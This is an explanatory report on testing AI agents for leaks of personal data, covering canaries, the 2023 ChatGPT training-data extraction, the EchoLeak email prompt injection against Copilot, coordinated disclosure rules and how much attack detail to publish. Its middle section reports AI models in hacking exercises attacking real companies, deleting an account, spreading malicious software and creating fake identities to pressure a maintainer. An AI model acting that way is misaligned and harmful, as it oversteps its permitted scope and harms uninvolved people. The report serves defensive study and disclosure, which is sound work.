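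The model completed more of the moderately unusual model-written emails than of any other kind, including the real ones. An audit with those canaries would therefore overstate the risk to an ordinary email. This suits an auditor who wants to protect the most exposed person, but not a bank that wants to estimate how many customers are at risk. The Enron emails are also an imperfect stand-in for private records, because they have been public for more than twenty years and the model may have been trained on them before fine-tuning.

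Even the same canary can give different readings. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite emails that each contained a four-digit code. They ranked the true code among all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to each, and calculated its exposure as log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank). A code ranked first scores about 13.3, and one ranked 5,000th scores 1.

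Canaries that appeared twice in the training data had exposure at the level expected by chance if no other canary appeared more often. Their exposure rose well above that level when the data also contained canaries that appeared up to 64 times. A developer who planted a few canaries and found nothing might have found a leak by planting more.

The position of the secret mattered most. If the code was in the email the model received, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it later from an email without the code, even after extensive repetition. If the model had to supply a code missing from the email, recall could become reliable. By analogy, a card number that a customer typed and the agent repeated may be safer than a reference number that appeared only in the agent's reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the inference from canaries to other training records "remains uncertain".

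### The 2023 extraction from ChatGPT

Outsiders can only test a finished model for memorization by trying to extract real text. The best-known attempt is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. ChatGPT had seemed to memorize little because its chatbot training kept it replying conversationally. The researchers found an odd input that made it drop this style and print passages from its training data about 150 times as often as in normal use.

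"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports recovering more than 10,000 distinct passages of ChatGPT's training data for about $200. A passage counted only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical to text in a collection of roughly nine terabytes of web text. In a sample searched for personal details, 16.9% of the outputs contained memorized ones, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

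No synthetic dataset could have revealed this leak, and asking the model ordinary questions would have suggested that it was safe. But the people whose details appeared had not agreed to take part, and the researchers could not know in advance whose details they would receive. They blacked out personal details in the examples they printed and told OpenAI before publishing. Much of the text was already on the public web, which reduced the harm, though someone whose old phone number resurfaces may disagree.

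OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from complying with the odd request, but this did not remove the memorized text. In an expanded version of the study, presented in 2025, the group instead used fine-tuning to undo the chatbot training and again recovered training data. Developers have also begun to report their own checks. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite Google's evaluations of Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, which measured how often the models reproduced sampled training passages exactly or approximately.

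### Between invented and live customer data

A tester who doubts that her invented records predict leakage of real data could try a middle step before attacking the live agent. The bank could replace the names and account numbers in past support chats with invented ones. The test would keep real customers' wording and confusion, and the tester would still have a list of planted details to score against.

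The text that remains in these de-identified chats can still identify a customer. A chat about a payment missed during a shift at the lighthouse identifies the lighthouse keeper without his name. The customers wrote to get help with a card, and nobody asked them whether their chats could be used for research. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data remains personal if someone could reasonably trace it to an individual. The bank would need a legal ground for reusing the chats and a contract with any outside tester. Zhao and colleagues note that European regulators reject blanket claims of anonymity and assess each case. Outsiders seldom get access to such chats. Lim and Neo used public coding sessions because the large developers keep their records of real use private.

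An organization could instead invite the tester to run the organization's real agent on real records, inside its own systems. This comes closest to what customers face, but a successful test exposes somebody's record. The organization can limit the exposure by having a program compare the agent's output with the database and report only the number of matches.

The bank's agreement may satisfy *The Menlo Report*, but under the GDPR it does not count as its customers' consent. The bank would probably rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems, which covers only processing that is strictly necessary. If invented records predict leaks equally well, it is hard to argue that real ones are necessary, so the legal argument depends partly on the unsettled question of whether synthetic tests predict leakage of real data. An organization can also use its own staff's data, as AISI did with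 its coding sessions, but European regulators are wary of employees' consent because it is hard to refuse an employer.

People can also test whether a system leaks their own data, as the bank's customer and her friend could. Both know which answers are true, and the GDPR entitles them to a copy of the personal data the bank holds about them, which they can check the system's answers against.

Testing with volunteers' real records covers fewer situations than testing with synthetic ones, because volunteers have only a few kinds of account between them and customers in arrears may be the least willing to join. Volunteers' files also mention people who never agreed to take part, such as a spouse or a landlord, and the agent might return a stranger's record instead of the volunteer's.

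### Simulated tests that reached real organizations

Invented data protects people only if the agent can't reach real systems. In July 2026, Claude models were found to have broken into the real systems of three organizations during hacking exercises, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had left the connection open.

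In one exercise, the fictional target company had almost the same name as a real one. When Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get what it needed from the fictional company, it found the real one online and attacked it instead. According to Anthropic's September assessment, it downloaded the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The September assessment added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read one person's private information. By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

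In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, which had been given false instructions. By its September report, it had concluded that the models also tended to ignore evidence that a system was real and to act recklessly to finish a task.

Part of the evidence came from replaying the Opus 4.7 incident with altered information. In the unaltered version, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and adding a message from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

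In the AISI incident, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

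In their November follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues examined why Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". They replayed the episode without internet access and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this information, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the scope, but when it continued the task without being asked, it still attacked in every replay. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 replays. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

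In a leakage test at a bank, filling the database with fictional customers does not stop an agent with a working mailbox from writing to a real stranger, or an agent with open web access from bringing real people's data into the test. This is true even though such a test is much milder than an exercise that asks a model to break into computers with its safeguards off. Anthropic wrote in July that a test range that holds only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

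The tester therefore has to check the network herself rather than rely on what she tells the model. She should block outgoing connections or allow only named addresses, try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before the test, and watch the logs while it runs. She should also look up every invented company name in case a real company uses it, and tell the agent which systems are in scope.

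Isolation makes tests somewhat less realistic, because many deployed agents browse the live web. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable trade-off with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time.

### An experiment with matched records

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of real and invented records in the same agent. Mitchell and colleagues compared memorization of the two, but their invented canaries differed from the real emails in style and content, so the results can't isolate the effect of using invented data.

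A bank could recruit 500 customers who agree to let it use their records in an isolated copy of its agent. For each customer, a tester would write an invented record with the same kinds of account, the same number of letters, the same errors and equally rare details. If a customer is the bank's only lighthouse keeper, for example, the invented one might be its only falconer. The tester would load both sets into the same copy and give the agent the same tasks for each, in random order. A program would score the output without any labels showing which records were real. The model would have to run on the bank's own machines, or under a contract that stops the developer from keeping the conversations.

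If the agent leaked real records in 4% of trials and invented ones in 2%, the tester would need about 1,140 independent trials with each kind of record for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated trials on one customer's file aren't fully independent, so she should plan for more.

To test for memorization, she could fine-tune the copy on half of the pairs and check whether it leaks details from that half more often than details from the other. She should also ask the model to pick out the invented customers. If it can, and it leaks their details at a different rate, evaluation awareness is a likely cause. If it can't, she should look for differences in the records themselves.

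If invented and real records leaked at the same rate across several agents, testers would have little reason to use real records. If invented records consistently leaked half as often, testers could double their estimates. The results would be hardest to use if the rates agreed on average but differed widely for unusual customers, who are also the easiest to identify from a leak. The bank would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model, because a newer one may be better at recognizing invented people.

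## Telling the developer first: coordinated disclosure

Suppose a copy of the bank's agent leaked invented customers' details six times in the researcher's 300 trials, each time through the document search. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get this finding to the developer before a thief can use it.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since it opened in 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) extends the practice beyond the finder and the developer to everyone else with a stake in the vulnerability. CERT/CC's shortest description of the process is to keep asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

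### From finding to publication

Before reporting the leak, the researcher should check that she didn't cause it. She may have given the copy wider permissions than the bank's agent has, or filed two customers' letters under one account number. A second person should repeat the test from her notes. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers vulnerabilities that OpenAI finds in other organizations' software, requires a security engineer who didn't find the problem to review every report before it goes out.

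She then writes the report from her notes. OpenAI's reports usually state the impact, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the problem. With an AI service, the time of each trial matters too, because the developer can change the model without announcing a new version. She should also say how many trials she ran and how many leaked. The bank may need the real street name that first made her suspicious, so it can find out whose file the agent exposed, but nobody else needs it.

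She sends the report through whatever private channel the developer offers, such as a form, a security email address or a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports. She should tell the bank as well, because it can switch the agent off while the developer works on a fix. If a real customer's data has leaked, the GDPR requires the bank to notify its regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the developer doesn't reply, she can report the flaw to CERT/CC, which forwards the reports it accepts and withholds the finder's name on request.

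The developer rates the severity, which largely decides how soon its engineers start work. Most of the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few judgements, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much data the attack exposes, into a score from 0 to 10.

The researcher can help while the developer prepares the fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, often suggests a fix. According to Google Project Zero (2019), several first patches were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. The researcher should therefore rerun her test on the repaired agent and add some questions that the developer hasn't seen, in case the fix blocks only the wording in her report.

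Publication usually means an advisory with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CERT/CC also invites the developer to comment and publishes the comment even if the developer disputes CERT/CC's assessment. The advisory credits the finder unless she prefers to stay anonymous. Credit matters because many finders receive no other reward. OpenAI's policy allows crediting an AI agent.

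### Deadlines and the case for them

People have always argued over who sets the publication date in coordinated disclosure. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let the developer decide. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Google's Project Zero now gives developers 90 days to release a fix. It calls the older arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", but CERT/CC uses that name for the whole process, including cases with a deadline.

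Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a developer 90 days to fix a reported vulnerability. If the developer releases a fix in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless the developer asks for an extension and can finish within another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, the developer has seven days instead of 90.

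Project Zero defends the deadline on the grounds that attackers may already know about a vulnerability before it is made public. Attackers regularly find or buy the same vulnerabilities that researchers report, and AI tools that search code for bugs are likely to make this more common. The developer could take its time if only it and the finder knew, but when attackers know too, each extra month of secrecy may protect the developer's reputation while users remain exposed.

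By July 2025, developers had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 vulnerabilities that Project Zero counted under its deadline. Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period in 2015. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities it had reported since then, developers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. One company's response time improved by 40% over seven years. Most developers can evidently meet such a deadline, but other researchers probably can't expect results this good. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, and a bank customer has much less influence than Google.

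One objection to publishing an unfixed vulnerability is that it helps criminals. Project Zero replies that its reports typically describe one link in a longer chain of weaknesses, so attackers would still need to do a lot of skilled work. This reply is less convincing for AI agents because a prompt injection is written in ordinary language, and a reader might be able to reuse a published one with little change. Project Zero also expects attackers to prefer disclosed bugs that need only a little more development. When a deadline passes without a fix, a researcher who has found a leak in an agent therefore has a stronger reason to publish fewer details than one who has found a memory error in a phone.

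CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is stricter about time and sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC may shorten the period if attackers are using the vulnerability and extend it if the repair requires changes to a technical standard. It considers 45 days already difficult for a large organization to meet. It also argues against staying silent until a fix arrives, because frustrated finders often publish on their own to force the developer to act. OpenAI commits to no timetable and usually waits for the developer's consent, but it may publish if the developer is unresponsive or careless.

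Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been testing earlier announcements. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team names the developer, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Project Zero considers these notices of little use to attackers because all complex software contains vulnerabilities. A notice about one bank's agent might help attackers more, because anyone with an account can start questioning it the same day.

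### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the startup Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The flaw, later named EchoLeak, let an outsider obtain data from Copilot by sending its user an email containing a prompt injection. The user didn't have to click on anything. According to United Nations University, Copilot could draw on emails, Teams conversations, and documents stored in OneDrive and SharePoint. Copilot's safeguards failed to separate instructions in a stranger's email from those of its user.

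*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Aim waited until the repair was complete before publishing on 11 June 2025. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" and that Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

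Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. According to the flaw's entry in a vulnerability database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no known exploitation on 14 June. This is reassuring, though a victim could easily have missed an attack that needed no click.

A strict 90-day deadline starting in January 2025 would have expired between 1 April and 1 May, and Aim would probably have published before the repair was complete. The delay protected Copilot's users, but it may have harmed other people. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Gruss hoped that publication would make other companies with similar flaws "wake up", but they didn't get the warning until June.

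Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3, which counts as critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, which counts as high. GCVE lists the judgements behind both scores. Both raters agreed that the attack was as easy as the system allows, which contributes 3.9 points, and that it could expose a great deal of confidential data. They differed on two other questions:

- **Scope**, or whether the attack harms something beyond the vulnerable component's own area of control. Microsoft judged that it did.
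- **Integrity**, or whether the attacker can alter information. Microsoft judged that the attacker could do so to a small degree, and the US database judged that the attacker couldn't.

The US database's answers give an impact of 3.6 points, and adding 3.9 gives a score of 7.5. Microsoft's answers give an impact of 4.7 points. The formula also multiplies the total by 1.08 when an attack crosses into another area, so Microsoft's score is (4.7 + 3.9) × 1.08, or 9.3. Changing the scope judgement alone would have raised the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

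Scope is hard to judge for AI agents because their job is to work with other systems. If the bank's agent exposes one customer's letters to another logged-in customer, the same formula gives 6.5 or 7.7, depending on whether the rater treats the document store as part of the agent. A rater could also argue that a leak in 2% of trials makes the attack complex, which would lower the scores to 5.3 and 6.3. The researcher could reasonably reply that a thief can simply ask again. She should send the developer the facts behind her rating as well as the number.

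### Where AI models don't fit

Conventional disclosure assumes that the developer can reproduce the problem, fix it and identify who else has it, all of which are harder with AI models.

If the bank's agent leaks in 2% of conversations, a developer who tries the researcher's question ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing no leak. The developer would need 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the report omits the trial counts, the developer could reasonably close it as impossible to reproduce.

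It may also be unclear how to fix a flaw in a model. A conventional vulnerability usually comes from a mistake in the code, which a programmer can find and correct. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or giving it a different purpose. People also expect models to make some mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable.

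A weakness in one system is often present in similar ones, because many products run on the same few models. Security researchers have faced this problem before with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Project Zero kept them private for 216 days, the longest of the ten extensions it lists. But only a small number of companies make processors. Nobody has a list of everyone who has connected a language model to a customer database, so researchers would have trouble notifying everyone affected.

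### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues suggest reporting flaws, a wider category than vulnerabilities. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour of a model that falls outside the intent and scope of its design. The CVE system defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The bank agent's leak is both. If the agent pushed customers in arrears to take out another loan, that would be a flaw but not a vulnerability, because nobody would be exploiting a weakness.

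The problem with this definition is that the developer writes the intent and scope, and could write them narrowly. Cattell and colleagues propose that developers publish fuller descriptions of what each model is for and widen them as people find common new uses. An independent panel would settle disputes over whether a behaviour counts as a flaw. It is uncertain whether developers would accept its rulings.

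*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security, proposed a reporting system for the wider category. As Longpre and Appel summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, researchers would fill in a standard form giving the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they would also report how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts, which the bank agent's developer would need to know.

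Under a safe harbour, developers would promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith researchers. In Longpre and Appel's version, a company would not take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher broke its published testing rules. They argue that broad terms of service, such as bans on reverse engineering or automatic data collection, deter people from looking for flaws. They also want companies to accept anonymous reports and to extend bug bounties to safety and trustworthiness problems.

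A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the forms and pass them to everyone affected, including model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. It would set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. The bank's customer could then send one report instead of guessing which other companies had built a similar agent.

Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, even affected ones, because it has seen wider sharing under embargo lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC, by contrast, has long shared reports with a trusted circle that often includes companies whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. Project Zero's caution seems right for a flaw in one product. But when dozens of companies probably share a flaw, telling only one leaves the rest exposed, so sharing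 reports through a coordinating center is worth the risk of a leak. The center could reduce that risk by first sending out only a description of the weakness.

### What AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors to find out how companies now treat such reports. The vendors came from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, so the sample covers model developers, AI applications and the tools for building them. It excludes companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, as the bank did. Piao, Woods and Li searched bug bounty platforms, vendors' websites and the standard file in which a site can list its security contact.

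Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36%. Of all vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 8% of companies that develop models had no channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine learning platforms.

Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. Piao and colleagues collected 140 statements from these policies saying whether a particular kind of problem was in scope. The table gives the counts for the main kinds. The percentages are shares of those statements, often based on ten or fewer, so they don't describe all 264 vendors.

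| Kind of problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Getting round limits on what a user may do | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Corrupting training data | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Inferring facts about the training data | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Disclosing information through unexpected behaviour | 7 | 2 | 78% |
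| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The wording of a report can therefore affect whether the developer accepts it. The developer may well reject a finding described as a jailbreak, but the same finding would qualify under every policy that mentions unauthorized access to data if the researcher writes, just as accurately, that one customer can read another's letters.

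Eight vendors justified their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable harm, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that the problem couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that model behaviour problems don't suit a bug bounty because they aren't separate bugs that it can fix directly.

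Google's argument is sound for a chatbot that can only talk, because someone who tricks it into writing an offensive poem gets nothing more than the poem. It fails for an agent with access to other people's records. Some vendors draw this line and accept a report only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to pay a bounty for each bad answer, but it doesn't justify having nowhere to send a report. OpenAI itself is one of eight vendors that offer a separate, unpaid channel for AI problems.

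Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors, 17% of the total, invite reports about AI or at least say where to send them. The 115 "silent" vendors have a reporting channel but don't mention AI in their policies, though some fix AI problems when they learn of them. The 103 "restrictive" vendors are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports.

The study covers policies up to August 2025 and can't show how companies treat the reports they receive. It does suggest a gap between the policies and reported harms. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents linked to these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about these problems. The incident database relies on press coverage, which favours embarrassing chatbot answers over less visible data leaks, so the real gap may be smaller.

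### What the law protects

A safe harbour appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. However, a safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. The bank, the agent's developer and the supplier of the underlying model may be three different companies, and a promise from one doesn't stop the others from suing.

In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalizes accessing computers without authorization. In May 2022, the Department of Justice (2022) said for the first time that prosecutors should not bring charges under it for good-faith security research. Such research must be done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". Researchers must also use their findings primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

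A test between the researcher's own account and her friend's fits this description well, as does a test with invented records on a copy. Pressing the live agent for strangers' bank details would be hard to describe as designed to avoid harm. *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*, a commentary by the law firm Kaufman & Canoles, notes that the policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't change the statute, which also provides for civil penalties. A company can still sue her. The announcement is now in the department's archive, so she should check the current manual for prosecutors before relying on it.

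British researchers have had less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime, and researchers have long campaigned for a defence covering their work. The minister Dan Jarvis said in a written answer on 23 February 2026 that the government was reviewing the Act (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The next day, the opposition proposed requiring ministers to review within a year whether such a defence was needed, according to the debate record in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

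In May 2026, the government promised to update the Act through a National Security Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called the promise "a genuine turning point". But Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that researchers had hoped for a legal safe harbour and that the proposal was "much narrower". Until a new defence becomes law, a researcher in Britain needs permission from whoever controls the system.

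Cattell and colleagues note that the EU's NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up disclosure processes, and that its Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers. These laws give a researcher somewhere to send her report, but they don't rule out a lawsuit over how she found the flaw.

### A written rule applied to the bank

Transluce, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, turns these considerations into a rule in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. It divides the problems it finds into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

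Transluce generally tells the developer first about a security vulnerability that is reproducible and clearly undesirable, that malicious people could soon use to cause harm, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. It publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It allows more time only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If it believes other systems have the same vulnerability, it may tell their developers too.

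Most problems with a model's behaviour, including flattery, deception and bad responses to users in a mental health crisis, fall into the other category. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It asks whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep consumers from choosing a safer product.

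The bank agent's leak through the document search is a security vulnerability under this rule. The researcher can reproduce it at a known rate, a thief could profit from it, and the developer can fix it by limiting each search to the logged-in customer's files. If she reports it on 1 March, she can publish on 30 April. In the meantime, she may warn other companies if she has good reason to think they built their agents the same way.

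A memorized conversation is harder to classify because it exposes confidential data, but retraining the model may not count as a feasible fix. If the developer agrees to retrain and needs 90 days, the rule lets the researcher wait. If it refuses, she has little reason to wait, but publishing the exact question that draws out the conversation would expose the customer. If the agent gave bad advice about debt, she could publish at once, because customers would benefit from knowing and thieves would gain nothing.

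Transluce also lists five exceptions. It may hold back information that would do more harm than good, and give the developer more detail than the public. It may also keep some test inputs from everyone, including the developer, to check later whether a fix works beyond the reported inputs. For the bank, this could mean reporting four of the six questions that caused leaks and saving two for the retest. Non-disclosure agreements may override the usual practice, and Transluce may redact personal information, such as the stranger's street name.

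Under the remaining exception, which is the most debatable, Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers, and it spares a researcher from warning someone who might sue her. But advance notice mainly protects customers, and the bank's customers didn't choose the developer or write its policy. If the developer has threatened researchers before, the researcher could send the report through CERT/CC and ask it to withhold her name.

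## Publishing the technique without the tooling

Once the developer has repaired the bank's agent, or the deadline has passed without a repair, the researcher has to decide how much of the attack to publish. One option is conceptual-level disclosure, which explains what a weakness is and why it exists but withholds the tooling. In practice, the amount of detail authors publish varies widely, from little more than an announcement to nearly a working program.

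### A ladder of detail

The table lists seven levels of detail, with the leak the researcher found in the agent's document search as the example. Each level normally includes those above it.

| What she publishes | What a defender gains | What another researcher gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists: the agent leaks customer data | The bank can switch the agent off, but other companies can't tell whether theirs has the flaw | A claim with nothing to check | A target worth trying |
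| Its class: the agent shows customers each other's letters | The part of a similar agent to inspect | A finding to count and compare with others | The kind of data to ask for |
| Its mechanism: the search covers every customer's files, and nothing checks who owns a letter | Enough to find and repair the same flaw in another product | An explanation to test on an imitation | An idea that still needs turning into working questions |
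| A template with placeholders: the form of the questions, with the subject left blank | Test cases for their own agent | Questions comparable to the original ones | Most of the wording |
| Cleaned examples: questions and replies with the sensitive parts removed | A picture of what a leak looks like in the logs | Evidence that the leaks she counted were real leaks | Wording that worked, minus whatever she removed |
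| Full prompts: all six questions as she typed them | An exact test of a repair | The means to repeat the experiment | Questions to paste into an unrepaired agent |
| Automated code: a program that writes questions, sends them and sorts the replies | A test to run on every new version | The means to extend the experiment to new models | A way to search many agents without understanding the flaw |

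Conceptual disclosure explains only how a technique works, while full prompts and automated code are tooling. Templates and cleaned examples fall in between. The less work they leave for the reader, the closer they are to tooling, so a template with a single blank is nearly a full prompt.

It takes two sentences to explain how the attack on the bank agent works. A developer with a similar agent could use them to check its own product the same day. A thief could also use them to work out what to ask, since anyone with an account can type a question. Because turning the explanation into an attack takes so little work, the researcher protects customers more by waiting for the repair before publishing than by leaving details out of the paper.

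The six questions concern ordinary card problems, so even after the repair they might work on a similar agent at another bank. She could reasonably publish the mechanism, the number of leaks and the repair, and leave out the questions and the program that sent them.

Other weaknesses take much more work to exploit, even after the technique is published. Someone who learns how to plant a hidden behaviour in a large model still has to train the model, which takes data, skill and expensive computers. Withholding the tooling protects people roughly in proportion to the work that remains.

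### The case for stopping at the mechanism

Supporters of conceptual-level disclosure can argue that the bank's developer needs to know the mechanism to repair the agent. The repair limits each search to the logged-in customer's files. If the engineers blocked only the six questions, others like them would still get through. Developers of similar agents need the same explanation. The bank's developer can also receive the questions privately, so it loses nothing if the paper omits them.

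A published tool helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. A skilled attacker who understands the mechanism might write working questions in an hour, so a published list would save only that hour. Someone who could never have written the questions gains the ability to attack. Such people presumably outnumber skilled attackers, so publishing a tool may mainly create new attackers.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a study of AI agents that hack on their own, describes a further risk of automated code. Anyone who obtains such an agent can aim it at a target whose owner never agreed to a test, and its potential for harm grows as the underlying models improve. A prompt tends to lose its value when the developer changes the model or adds a filter, but a program that relies on a language model can improve with no further work from its author once a user connects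 a newer model.

Withholding is also easier to reverse than publishing. The researcher can release the six questions next year if withholding them turns out to have been pointless, but she can't recall them once other people have copies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, make a similar distinction for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon or attack computers. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the research programme MATS, and Gleave runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. They accept that a non-disclosure agreement should cover harmful model outputs and full prompts, because criminals could use a powerful jailbreak to extract dangerous information before the developer blocks it. They want researchers to be able to describe the work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or an agreed period has passed.

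The argument is weaker where nobody understands the mechanism. It is clear how to limit a document search, but a researcher who finds a jailbreak may only be able to guess why it works, in which case the examples are the best evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That suggests developers need some of the prompts, but not that the public does. The argument also depends on the tool being hard to rebuild from the description, which may not be true when an attack consists of ordinary sentences.

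### Four release decisions

Four papers show how researchers apply this reasoning. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) measures how chatbots' safeguards hold up over long conversations. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how false documents can mislead agents that research a topic online and write reports about it. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) presents a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) describes altering models so that they ignore marked passages of text, which would be dangerous in a model that screens documents for people.

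| Source | Published | Withheld | Who can get the rest | Whether developers were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | A model that writes attacks, evaluation code, conversation logs | The prompts that worked, and two of the five test objectives | Researchers who ask the author | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Abstracted templates, evaluation code, aggregate results, a defence | Sets of false documents, scripts that build them, tools for planting them | No route given | Not mentioned |
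| Alotaibi and Ahmed | The program, its library of strategies, its starting prompts | The full collection of attacks it found | Developers of the tested models, on request | No |
| Russinovich | The method, detection tools, generators of training data | The altered models | Researchers approved one request at a time | Not mentioned, but he used only open-weight models |

Withholding the tooling achieves little if readers can recreate it from the published material.

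Pan and colleagues come closest to meeting their own stated aim, which was to withhold the parts that would "most directly lower the cost of real-world misuse". An attacker without the documents, scripts and planting tools would have to make them. They published the explanation because people already use such agents in research, journalism and decision-making, and nobody can design a defence without knowing the threat. They ran the whole experiment offline, on local copies of three open-source programs, and changed nothing on the live web.

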